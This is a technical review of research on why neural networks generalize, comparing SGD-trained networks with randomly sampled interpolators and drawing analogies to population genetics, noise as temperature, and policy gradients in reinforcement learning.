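In a population, a phenotype's frequency has its full effect on which phenotype arrives first, but a much weaker effect on where the population spends its time in the long run. The corresponding question for neural networks is whether training ends at each function in proportion to the share of weight settings that produce it. This matters because an overparameterized network can usually fit its training data with an enormous number of functions, most of which do poorly on new inputs, yet trained networks tend to generalize, meaning they do well on new inputs too.

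Many researchers think neural networks generalize because SGD steers towards good functions. Others credit the parameter-function map. If most weight settings that fit the data produce functions that generalize well, almost any method of fitting the data would reach such a function. Chiang and colleagues named this idea the volume hypothesis.

### Most random networks compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated the function prior, P(f), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network with seven binary inputs and two layers of 40 units between the inputs and the output. The units were ReLUs, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The team drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. When they ranked the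 functions from most to least common, the function at rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

The most common function therefore takes up about 1.1% of all weight settings, and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. If the formula holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can confirm the formula over only about the first ten, and the rest is extrapolation.

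The common functions are simple. Zhang and colleagues found that the most common of all, in the same kind of network, gives the same answer to every input. A function's complexity here is roughly the length of its shortest description. No program can compute this in general, so researchers measure how far a standard compression method can shorten the string of 128 answers. The 2018 paper applied a bound from information theory, in which K is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants of the map:

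P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

The bound also works well for the map from RNA sequences to structures. It is closely related to the limit on φ that Dingle and colleagues tested, and has the same weakness that a simple function can still be rare.

### What fitting the data does to the prior

A random interpolator, drawn from the networks that get every training example right, computes f with probability

P(f given the data) = P(f) / P(S)

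if f fits the training set S, and zero otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit.

If only three functions fit the data, with priors of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, then a random network fits with probability P(S) = 1.011 × 10⁻⁴, and the three functions' probabilities given a fit are 98.9%, 0.99% and 0.099%. The training set rules out other functions but leaves the ratios between these three unchanged, so the bias in the prior carries over to the networks that fit. The volume hypothesis is that SGD behaves approximately like a random draw from those networks.

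### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both probabilities for the same functions. Their main experiment used a network with two layers of 1,024 units and 10,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They defined a function by the labels a network gave to 100 other images. There are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images, so the average function has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

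To estimate the probabilities under SGD, they trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it made no errors on the training images, and counted how often each labelling came up. Guessing weights until a network gets 10,000 images right would take far too long, so they approximated this. As the layers of a random network become infinitely wide, its outputs follow a known distribution called a Gaussian process. They adjusted this distribution to the training labels and drew from it a million times.

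The two estimates typically agreed within a factor of ten for the most common functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. Trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, against 1.61% for the random draws, so SGD added no accuracy in this case.

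A factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude, but it matters to someone who wants to know which of two common functions a particular training run will reach. The method also gives no estimate for rare functions that appear in neither sample. The match held, more closely in some cases than in others, for networks that classified film reviews, radar data and images of clothing.

The choice of training algorithm shifted the probabilities somewhat. Among variants of SGD, Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and a higher learning rate undid part of the increase. With a different loss, larger batches reduced the error instead. Mingard and colleagues regard all of these as second-order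 effects on top of the prior.

Random guessing and training no longer matched when 20% of the training images had random labels. Random labels make every function that fits the data complicated, which leaves much smaller differences in probability between the functions. The functions common to both samples then made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The trained networks also had a much higher average error, 13.4% against 5.8% for the random draws. The biological cases would suggest this result, since a bias can override the other influences on a search only if it is strong enough.

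Mingard and colleagues propose the arrival of the frequent as an analogy, which they prefer to comparisons with a system at equilibrium. They stopped most runs when the error first reached zero, much as Schaper and Louis recorded which phenotype fixed first. However, the match between random guessing and training also held in a test with Adagrad that continued until the network had made 64 error-free passes through the data, so it doesn't seem to depend on stopping early, at least in that setting.

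### Weakening the bias on purpose

A correlation between P(f) and the results of training could have another cause, such as a property of the network that affects both. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) therefore changed the prior to see how this affected training. They used networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. Larger random starting weights weaken such a network's bias towards simple functions.

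The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picked one of these functions uniformly at random did no better than a coin toss on the test inputs. Networks with the strong bias generalized much better on simple targets than networks with the weak bias, and both did badly on very complex targets.

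The size of the gap is surprising, because even the weakly biased networks gave their simplest functions a prior about 10²⁵ times the average. But the number of functions grows as 2^K with complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), a class of functions that is ten bits more complex contains about 1,000 times as many functions, each about 1,000 times less probable, so the total probability of the class stays the same. If P(f) falls only half as fast per bit, each function is 32 times less probable, so the total probability of the class is 32 times higher. Complex functions then dominate, although each is rare. In the strongly biased networks, the total probability was nearly the same at every complexity, while the weakly biased ones almost always computed complex functions, and SGD could not overcome this.

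In biological terms, the combined frequency of a class of phenotypes matters as well as the frequency of each one. A simple phenotype can be more common than any other and still be less common than many rare phenotypes combined.

The experiment may be confounded, because the size of the starting weights also affects how SGD moves. But the team's calculation from the prior and the data accurately predicted the results of training, which makes it more likely that the prior is responsible.

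The simplicity bias also isn't universal. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the complexity of functions computed by networks with random weights and found that it depends on the components. ReLU units favour simple functions at any depth and weight size. With tanh units, complexity rises steeply as the network gets deeper or the weights get larger. Connections that let a signal skip a layer reduce the complexity again. A network's designer can therefore change which functions are common, whereas the bias of the RNA map comes from physics.

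### Sixteen images

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis by drawing random weights, keeping the networks that made no training errors, and comparing them with networks trained by SGD. They concluded that the two kinds of network generalize about equally well and that SGD plays only a secondary role. Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and came to a different conclusion.

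The experiment used LeNet, a small image network, and 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. It compared 2,000 trained networks with 2,000 randomly guessed ones, all of which labelled the 16 images correctly. When the starting weights were uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original study, the trained networks labelled 83.6% of new images correctly and the guessed networks 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales the random weights according to the size of each layer, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the guessed networks' accuracy stayed about the same.

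The explanation is that the scale of a ReLU network's weights strongly affects SGD but not random guessing. Doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the network's outputs without changing which label gets the higher score. But large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once all 16 images are classified correctly. The gradient is then tiny, the weights hardly move, and training effectively stops at the first function that fits.

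With smaller starting weights, the loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then moves towards functions with larger margins, so the training images lie further from the boundary where the label would flip. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data perfectly, and accuracy on new images improved in almost every case. They infer that the functions SGD reaches take up only a small volume among all those that fit.

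The results so far look like this as error rates on new inputs.

| Task | Training examples | Trained networks | Random interpolators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 10,000 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Odd or even digits, 20% of labels random | 10,000 | 13.4% | 5.8% |
| Radar data | 301 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| 0 or 7, large starting weights | 16 | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| 0 or 7, standard starting weights | 16 | 3.7% | about 17% |

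Training does much better than guessing only in the last row. It does much worse in the second row, so SGD's departures from the prior do not always improve generalization.

This partly corrects the comparison between fitness and loss. Zhang and colleagues treat all functions that fit the data as equally fit. These functions make the same number of errors, but one with a larger margin can reach a lower loss, which is what SGD minimizes, with weights of the same size. The 16-image experiment with standard starting weights may therefore be a case in which something like selection overrides frequency. With large starting weights, almost no gradient remains to select among the functions, so training finds the common ones.

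### Width and depth

A network has more weights if it has more units in each layer (greater width) or more layers (greater depth). Peleg and Hein varied width and depth separately, using LeNet and two other types of network on pairs of classes from MNIST and from CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, with at most 32 training images. For each setting they collected 100 networks that fitted the data, and they repeated this with four different training sets.

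| Change | Random guessing | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| More width | Accuracy about the same, and about as many guesses needed to fit the data | Accuracy clearly better |
| More depth | Accuracy worse, and more guesses needed to fit the data | Accuracy worse or unchanged |

Widening the network helped SGD but not guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the gain to the training method. Extra depth hurt guessing throughout and usually hurt SGD too, which they attribute to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with plenty of data.

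Peleg and Hein's narrowest network generalized much better when they trained it on 400 images than when they trained it on a few. So even narrow networks have weight settings that generalize well, but SGD does not find them with so little data.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorization, a common simplified model of a neural network, when the width is large compared with the depth. In that case, gradient descent generalizes but random interpolators do not.

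### Counting weight settings with larger training sets

Peleg and Hein's results, from at most 32 training images, count against the volume hypothesis. Yang and colleagues found support for it using far more training data and a different sampling method. In many of their models, most low-loss weight settings generalized about as well as carefully optimized SGD or better, although in one example this was no longer true once the network was wide enough. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the two studies disagree because of the amount of training data, so they tested amounts in between. They trained networks to recognize all ten classes in MNIST and in a similar collection of clothing images, using 30, 300 or 600 training images. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to −1 or 1, so the number of weight settings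 was finite.

Guessing is hopeless at this size. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate g, the number of weight settings with a given training accuracy and a given test accuracy. The algorithm walks through the weight settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts a step from one pair of accuracies to another with probability

min(1, g(current pair) / g(new pair))

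so it readily moves to pairs that few settings produce and only reluctantly to pairs that many produce. After each step, it multiplies the estimate of g for the pair it is on by a factor greater than 1, which discourages it from coming back. When it has visited all the pairs about equally often, it reduces the factor and continues. By the end, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers.

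Among the settings with no training errors, the estimates peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so random guessing would almost certainly produce that accuracy. Gradient descent's advantage over it generally shrank as the training set grew.

Training-set size probably explains much of the conflict, but not all of it. Width and how the starting weights are chosen also change how far SGD departs from the prior, and the 16-image experiments show that the departure can be large. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) still says that the match between guessing and gradient descent has been verified on small variants of MNIST, which seems too strong given Peleg and Hein's results.

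*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) introduced a way to estimate a network's local volume, the chance that random weights would fall in the region around it where its behaviour stays the same. Networks that overfitted had smaller local volumes than networks that generalized, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Local volume also fell during training, so SGD moves into regions that random sampling would rarely hit. The estimates are approximate, and the paper concludes that more research is needed to accept or reject specific versions of the hypothesis.

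### Why redundancy makes simple functions common

None of these experiments explains why functions that generalize take up so much volume. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, attribute this to redundancy. They assume that a small network, the teacher, labels every input correctly, and they consider a wider network, the student, whose random weights each take one of Q values, including zero.

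The student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's units and the others have no influence on the output. A unit has no influence if its outgoing weight is zero, whatever its incoming weights are.

Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has one layer of 5 units, the student has one layer of 500 units, and Q = 16. Copying the teacher fixes 500 incoming weights and all 500 outgoing weights, leaving 49,500 free. A function that needs 250 units fixes 25,500 weights, leaving 25,000 free. Counting only settings of this kind, the teacher's simpler function has 16^24,500 (a number with about 29,500 digits) times as many as the other function. The same effect causes much of the bias in Dawkins's biomorphs.

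This leads to a guarantee for random interpolators. Let p be the probability that random weights give a function equivalent to the teacher's. Guessing until the data fit takes at most about 1/p tries on average, because the teacher's function always fits, so the procedure effectively chooses among about 1/p functions. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs survives n random training examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn). To keep the chance of accepting any such function below δ, n has to grow with the logarithm of 1/p. The exact condition that Buzaglo and colleagues prove is

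n > (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

In the example, p is at least 16^(−1,000) because copying the teacher fixes 1,000 weights. The next table shows how many training examples guarantee an error below 10% with 95% confidence. The third column gives the classical estimate, which treats every weight setting of the student as a separate candidate.

| Student's units | Student's weights | Examples, counting all weights | Examples, using redundancy |
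|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,050 | 140,000 | 15,000 |
| 500 | 50,500 | 1.4 million | 28,000 |
| 5,000 | 505,000 | 14 million | 153,000 |

A hundredfold increase in weights raises the requirement tenfold instead of a hundredfold. These numbers are sufficient, but the number a real network needs may be far lower.

The argument requires weights that take a limited set of values, because an outgoing weight that varies continuously has zero probability of being exactly zero. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth by showing that a small network that fits the data can be built into a larger one in many ways, and that the larger network still computes nearly the same function when all its weights shift slightly. The set of such weight settings therefore has nonzero volume, and this volume is much larger than that of the settings that fit the training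 data but generalize badly.

If a network of width w and depth d matches the true function closely, then a random interpolator of width W and depth D has an error on new inputs of at most about

wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic factors and constants, where n is the number of training examples. With w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound adapts to the smallest adequate network, even though nobody has to know how small that network is.

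Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, their bound on the error is roughly that share times the width W. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 1,000, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing, so the result is of little use for wide networks with noisy data.

In both theorems, the guarantee weakens slightly as width increases. The theorems explain why overparameterization does little harm to random interpolators, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that the performance of guessing did not depend on width, but they do not explain why SGD improves with width. Both theorems also assume that a small network matches the true function, which is plausible for many structured tasks but hard to check for real ones.

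### More weights are not a larger population

A larger population can find rare phenotypes sooner and lets selection act on smaller differences in fitness. Extra weights had neither effect on random guessing. Wider networks fitted the data about as often as narrow ones, so the number of weights is a poor analogue of population size.

Overparameterization corresponds more closely to the degree of phenotype bias, though it is more a precondition for strong bias than a way to adjust it. Extra weights give a network the redundancy that makes some functions far more common than others, as unused lines do for biomorphs and positions that tolerate several letters do for RNA. But the 2018 argument implies that adding weights should change P(f) little once a network can compute practically every function, and Teney and colleagues found that width has no effect on the complexity of random networks.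 The type of unit and, in some networks, the depth change the bias much more.

Width may have a different role under SGD. One proposal, discussed at the start of the report, is that gradient descent selects from variation already present in the random starting weights. A wider network would then start with more variants, so width would resemble mutation supply. The proposal is consistent with the gain from width that Peleg and Hein found, but they did not test it, and larger margins explain their result without it.

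All of this evidence comes from small tasks, largely because guessing takes so many tries. If a random function has an even chance of getting each label right, it fits 16 examples with two possible labels once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples once in 4.3 billion. Beyond that, researchers have to use substitutes for guessing, such as infinitely wide networks or networks with weights of −1 and 1. Measuring the functions also takes many training runs. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its labels on at most 100 inputs, so two networks that count as the same function may disagree on many other images. They estimate that doubling the number of inputs would roughly square the number of training runs, from a million to a trillion.

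Most of these networks sort images into two classes. Nobody has made the comparison for a large language model or for a system that acts in an environment, where the set of possible behaviours is much richer and the best ones may not be simple. The experiments also compare only functions that make no training errors, so they cannot show whether training would find a common function instead of a rare one that fits the data better. The 16-image experiment comes closest to testing this, and in it SGD moved away from the common functions as soon as its starting weights gave it a gradient to follow.

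## Learning rate and gradient noise

During training, both the gradient and the random choice of batches move a network's weights, and the learning rate affects how strongly the random choice moves them. Researchers have proposed two biological counterparts for the learning rate. One is the inverse of population size, in which case raising the learning rate strengthens chance relative to selection and so favours common functions. The other is heritable variation, in which case raising it makes the network respond faster to the loss, with no obvious advantage for common functions.

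### Learning rate as temperature

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is a × w²/2, a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0. The number a, called the curvature, measures how steep the bowl is. The true gradient is a × w, but SGD estimates it from a batch of B examples. If the gradients of single examples vary around the true one with variance c, the estimate has variance c/B. SGD multiplies the estimate by the learning rate, η, so each step adds chance movement with variance η²c/B. Meanwhile the gradient keeps pulling the weight back towards zero. For small steps, the two effects balance when

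variance of w = ηc / (2aB)

A particle jiggling in the same bowl at temperature T has variance T/a, because the probability of finding it at a given point is proportional to e^(−loss/T). The two variances are equal if

T = ηc / (2B)

Doubling the learning rate therefore doubles the temperature, and doubling the batch size halves it.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derived the version for many weights. They assume small steps, batch noise that follows a bell curve and is about equally strong throughout the region SGD visits, and a bowl-shaped loss in that region. These assumptions often fail early in training, before SGD gets close to a minimum. The result also describes only how far the weights vary around one minimum, not which minimum SGD finds.

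Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study which minima training tends to reach. If the noise were equally strong in every direction and at every weight setting, after a very long time the probability of each setting would be proportional to e^(−loss/T). The probability of a minimum is the sum of the probabilities of the settings around it, so a wide minimum can be more probable than a deeper but narrower one.

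### When noise favours the more common function

Suppose a common function takes up a volume V1 of the possible weight settings and has a loss of L1, while a rare one has a smaller volume V2 and a lower loss L2. If the loss is roughly constant within each region, the long-run odds are

odds of common against rare = (V1 / V2) × e^(−(L1 − L2) / T)

The odds are even when

T = (L1 − L2) / ln(V1 / V2)

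With a volume ratio of one million and a loss difference of 0.01, the crossover is at T = 0.01 / 13.8, or about 0.00072. The table shows how abrupt the change is for batches of 32 examples and c = 1.

| Learning rate | Temperature | Long-run share of time at the common function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| 0.045 | 0.0007 | 38% |
| 0.064 | 0.001 | 98% |
| 0.090 | 0.0014 | 99.9% |

The formula has the same form as the one for small populations, with T in place of 1/(2N), so a temperature of 0.00072 corresponds to a population of about 690.

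Volume ratios can be far larger than a million in a network with many weights. The width of a minimum in each direction is proportional to 1/√curvature, so doubling the curvature in 100 directions shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The crossover temperature for the same loss difference then drops to about 0.0003.

Raising the temperature eventually stops the network from fitting the data, because the weight settings that do not fit take up by far the most volume. If these settings have 10¹² times the volume of the common function and a loss of 0.69 (the loss for guessing between two labels), while the common function has a loss of 0.01, they become more probable than the common function above a temperature of about 0.025. In this example, the learning rates at which noise favours the common function and the network still fits the data span only a factor of about 34.

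*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes a looser version of this picture. It hypothesizes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimizes U − T × S, where U is the average training loss and S is the entropy of the weights, a measure of how widely they spread. T must rise with the learning rate but need not be proportional to it. The expression closely resembles free fitness in population genetics, with loss in place of negative fitness.

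### Experiments with learning rate and batch size

Smith and Le tested whether the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines accuracy on new images. They trained a network with one layer of 800 ReLU units on 1,000 MNIST images, with a learning rate of 1 and batches of 1 to 1,000 images. With fewer than about 10 images per batch, the network did not train. As batch size increased beyond that, accuracy on new images after 10,000 steps rose to a peak and then fell.

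At higher learning rates, accuracy peaked at larger batch sizes. The best batch size stayed proportional to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, as expected if a particular temperature gives the best results. Accuracy fell once the learning rate exceeded about 3, which the paper attributes to steps too large for the small-step approximation.

Small batches gave no benefit in a linear model, whose loss has only one minimum. This is expected if noise helps by steering SGD between minima. In the 800-unit network, an explicit penalty on large weights removed much of the benefit of small batches, so noise is not the only way to obtain it.

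These experiments measured accuracy, not the loss and volume of each solution, so they support the ratio as the controlling quantity but do not show that training reached a more common function instead of one with a lower training loss. Mingard and colleagues compared functions and found that batch size and learning rate had only second-order effects on which ones SGD reached. With one type of loss, larger batches reduced the error, which the temperature picture does not explain.

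SGD may also never reach the long-run odds, because it has to cross the barriers between minima. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. At a temperature of 0.001, a barrier of 0.01 multiplies the time by e^10, or about 22,000, and a barrier of 0.05 multiplies it by about 5 × 10²¹. SGD would then usually stay in one of the first minima it reached, which is closer to the arrival of the frequent than to a long-run balance. This is consistent with Keskar and colleagues' finding, cited by Smith and Le, that noise helps most at the start of training.

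### Learning rate as heritable variation

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a basic identity of evolutionary theory. Types with above-average fitness become more common, so selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. A covariance equals a slope times a variance, which gives

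change in average trait = variance of trait × slope of relative fitness

If the trait has a variance of 4 and each extra unit raises relative fitness by 0.05, the trait's average rises by 0.2 per generation. With a variance of 1, it rises by 0.05. As the variants get closer together, the slope of fitness against the trait approaches the gradient at a single point, and the equation looks like a step of gradient descent with the variance as the learning rate.

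With many traits, the variance becomes a matrix that also contains the covariances between traits. For plain gradient descent, Frank puts the learning rate on the diagonal of this matrix and zeros everywhere else, as if the population varied equally in every direction. He describes his law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to determine whether evolution and SGD end up at the same solutions.

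Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, makes more specific assumptions. The population reproduces asexually, mutation adds a random amount with variance μ² to each trait regardless of whether it helps, and fitness does not depend on which other types are present. A lineage's traits follow a bell curve with a small variance σ², and the logarithm of fitness is roughly quadratic across it. Multiplying a bell curve by a fitness that rises exponentially shifts its centre without changing its width, so each generation

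new average = old average + σ² × gradient of log fitness

Mutation then increases the variance by μ². Starting from one individual, the variance is μ² after one generation, 2μ² after two and 3μ² after three, so the learning rate keeps growing. To hold it steady, Grimmer follows only a randomly chosen part of the lineage, and the random choice shifts the average. The variance of this shift has to be

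noise variance = μ² − (new σ² − old σ²)

Lowering the learning rate from 0.0100 to 0.0091 adds 0.0009 to the noise variance, and raising the rate reduces the variance. Plain SGD with a constant learning rate and no added noise satisfies the equation only if μ is zero. In the equivalent population, no new mutations would arise and selection would barely reduce the existing variation.

Grimmer argues that temperature does not belong in a model of evolution. When the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, the environment's temperature would have to fall on the same schedule, for no biological reason. This objection is fair if the aim is to simulate evolution. But σ² in his model is the variance of whichever part of the lineage the modeller chooses to follow, so it need not match the variation in the actual population.

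### What doubling the learning rate does

The two proposals are easier to compare if we separate the response to selection from chance. In a population with trait variance σ², selection moves the average trait by σ² times the gradient of log fitness. The average of N randomly drawn offspring also differs by chance from their parents' average, with variance σ²/N. The same reasoning as for the single weight gives a temperature of 1/(2N) for any σ².

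| Change | Movement along the gradient | Variance of chance movement | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the heritable variance, same N | doubles | doubles | unchanged |
| Double the population size, same variance | unchanged | halves | halves |
| Double the batch size | unchanged | halves | halves |
| Double the learning rate | doubles | quadruples | doubles |

Doubling the learning rate is therefore like doubling the heritable variance and halving the population at the same time. The extra variance speeds up adaptation, and the smaller population shifts the long-run odds towards common functions. Each comparison describes part of the learning rate's effect, but only the change in population size affects which function noise favours.

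In real populations under weak selection, mutation adds μ² to the heritable variance σ² each generation and drift removes about σ²/N, so the variance settles at about Nμ². Larger populations therefore usually have more heritable variation and weaker drift, whereas in neural network training a higher learning rate comes with more noise.

By this calculation, SGD behaves like a population of size B/(ηc). A learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 50 and c = 1 give 500, but this number measures only the strength of chance. A real population of 500 also produces 500 offspring that compete with each other. A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't let the network try more functions, so it doesn't increase anything like the mutation supply. Frank notes that when noise dominates, the path of a single set of weights samples many nearby points over time, much as a population does at one moment. Those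 points don't compete with each other, so SGD has no counterpart to clonal interference.

### Batches as different environments

Batch noise has another possible counterpart in biology. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, compare batches with the conditions that different individuals meet in the same generation. In their model, each individual draws an environment at random every generation. When selection is strong and mutation weak, this roughly amounts to shrinking the population from N to

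effective N = N / (1 + V / f²)

where f is the average fitness and V is the variance of a genotype's fitness across environments. If the standard deviation is half the average, the population behaves as if it were 20% smaller. Drift is stronger among genotypes whose fitness varies a lot, which favours generalists that do reasonably well everywhere.

Simulated populations of 128 individuals with eight-site genotypes and 100 possible environments contained more generalists and had a lower average fitness than populations that evolved in the average environment. The populations exposed to many environments also contained more genotypes whose neighbours had similar fitness, so the noise favoured robustness as well. The comparison with neural network training holds only if each batch comes from a single environment. Ferretti and colleagues point out that shuffling the data from all environments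 together hides the differences between them.

Ordinary SGD may still penalize disagreement between examples through the size of its steps. In the one-weight bowl, a full step has the same effect as many tiny steps in a slightly steeper bowl, as if the loss contained an extra term of about η/4 times the squared gradient. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) generalizes this by adding learning-rate-dependent terms to the loss so that many tiny steps are equivalent to one ordinary step. The squared gradient, averaged over batches, stays above zero at a minimum whenever the examples' gradients differ there, so SGD somewhat avoids such minima even if their loss is low.

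A large learning rate can also prevent SGD from settling in a minimum. Each step in the bowl multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηa, so if the curvature a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, SGD cannot settle in a minimum with a curvature above 20, however low the loss is there. Grimmer reports that Kucharavy and colleagues compared flat minima to survival of the flattest.

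### When the noise is uneven or disappears

The temperature picture treats c as a constant, but the noise depends on the weights and differs between directions. Smith and Le looked at one weight just after random initialization and found that the gradients of single examples formed two peaks instead of a bell curve. Averages over batches of 30 images had one slightly skewed peak, so the bell curve is a reasonable approximation for batches of that size.

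With a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is proportional to its error, so a network that fits every example exactly has zero gradient on every batch. The gradient noise and the temperature are then zero, and the weights stop moving. Unlike a finite population, which keeps drifting among equally fit genotypes, the network does not keep moving until the more common functions dominate.

Between these extremes, SGD can drift towards parameter values where the noise is weaker. In a unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight of equal size, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other, so noise multiplies the weights by a random factor instead of adding a random amount. If the factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its average is 1, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 1,000 steps, a typical weight has shrunk to less than 1%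 of its original size.

Now suppose that larger weights would lower the loss. Let m be the average proportional rate at which the gradient makes them grow, per unit of learning rate, and let v be its variance between batches. Near zero, the weights typically shrink anyway if

η > 2m / v

With m = 0.01 and v = 1, this happens at learning rates above 0.02. Once both weights are zero, their gradients are also zero, so SGD cannot bring the unit back, just as selection cannot restore a lost variant without a new mutation. The function without the unit is simpler, and more weight settings probably produce it because of the redundancy Buzaglo and colleagues describe. Noise would then have favoured a more common function over one with a lower loss. But this calculation is for a single unit near zero, and the other units in a full network might change the result.

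### Gradients and blind mutation

Following a gradient is far more efficient than making random mutations. In a network with a million weights, only about a thousandth of the length of a typical small random step lies along the gradient, so a gradient step of the same length lowers the loss roughly 1,000 times as much as a typical helpful random step.

Grimmer argues that evolution also follows gradients. Individual mutations are random with respect to fitness, but selection among many variants moves the population's average up the slope of fitness. This is convincing for a population that already varies in every relevant direction, but in the mutation-limited regime the population has to wait for the right mutant. Plain gradient descent corresponds to a population that varies equally in every direction and so never has to wait.

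Even blind search can find something extremely rare if it keeps partial progress. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* uses the example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one guess per second, finding the combination would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the correct letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even with a single lock and no population. A function's rarity is therefore a poor guide to how long SGD takes to find it, as long as each small step towards it lowers the loss.

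Gradient descent may still favor common functions. Suppose a network can produce the correct output through either of two features, which always agree on the training data. The first feature's contribution is the sum of 1,000 weights, and the second's is a single weight. All 1,001 weights start at zero and receive the same gradient, so the first feature grows 1,000 times as fast. When the error reaches zero, the first feature supplies 99.9% of the output, and no gradient remains to strengthen the second.

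## A rare behaviour with a higher reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries behaviours, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Training cannot reinforce a behaviour that the model never tries, so it often lacks the gradual improvements that can lead gradient descent to a rare function. Among the common ways to train a network, reinforcement learning is therefore the most like a population waiting for a rare mutation.

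### The push on each behaviour

A policy assigns a probability to each behaviour the model could choose. A softmax policy computes the probabilities from adjustable scores, one per behaviour. If θ_i is the score of behaviour i, its probability is

p_i = e^(θ_i) / (sum of e^(θ_j) over all behaviours j)

Suppose that behaviour i earns reward r_i, and call the average reward under the current policy R. Raising θ_i by a small amount d raises p_i by d × p_i × (1 − p_i) and lowers the probability of every other behaviour j by d × p_i × p_j. Multiplying each change by the matching reward and adding them up gives the change in the average reward, d × p_i × (r_i − R). Gradient ascent therefore updates each score by

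new θ_i = old θ_i + learning rate × p_i × (r_i − R)

Like the product of mutation rate and fixation probability, this formula multiplies how often a variant turns up by how good it is.

Suppose that a common behaviour has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 0.5, a rare one has a probability of 0.00001 and a reward of 1, and every other behaviour has a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.00501. The push on a behaviour is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.01 × 0.495, or about 0.005, for the common behaviour and 0.00001 × 0.995, or about 0.00001, for the rare one. The push on the common behaviour is about 500 times as large, even though its reward is half as large. To get an equal push, the rare behaviour would need a reward of about 490.

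These are averages, whereas a real training run estimates the update from episodes, which are single attempts by the model. The common behaviour first appears after about 100 episodes on average, and the rare one after about 100,000. Until the rare behaviour appears, its higher reward has no effect on training.

### How long the better behaviour takes to win

Suppose that training could calculate the exact average update, so that even an untried behaviour received its small update. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that training then always converges to the best behaviour. Their upper limit on the remaining shortfall in reward after t steps is proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best behaviour during training. If c is ten times smaller, guaranteeing the same shortfall takes 100 times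 as many steps.

The delay can be large even when the starting probabilities are similar. In one of their examples, three behaviours earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best behaviour started with a probability of 5% and the second best with 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When those probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards the second-best behaviour and needed more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

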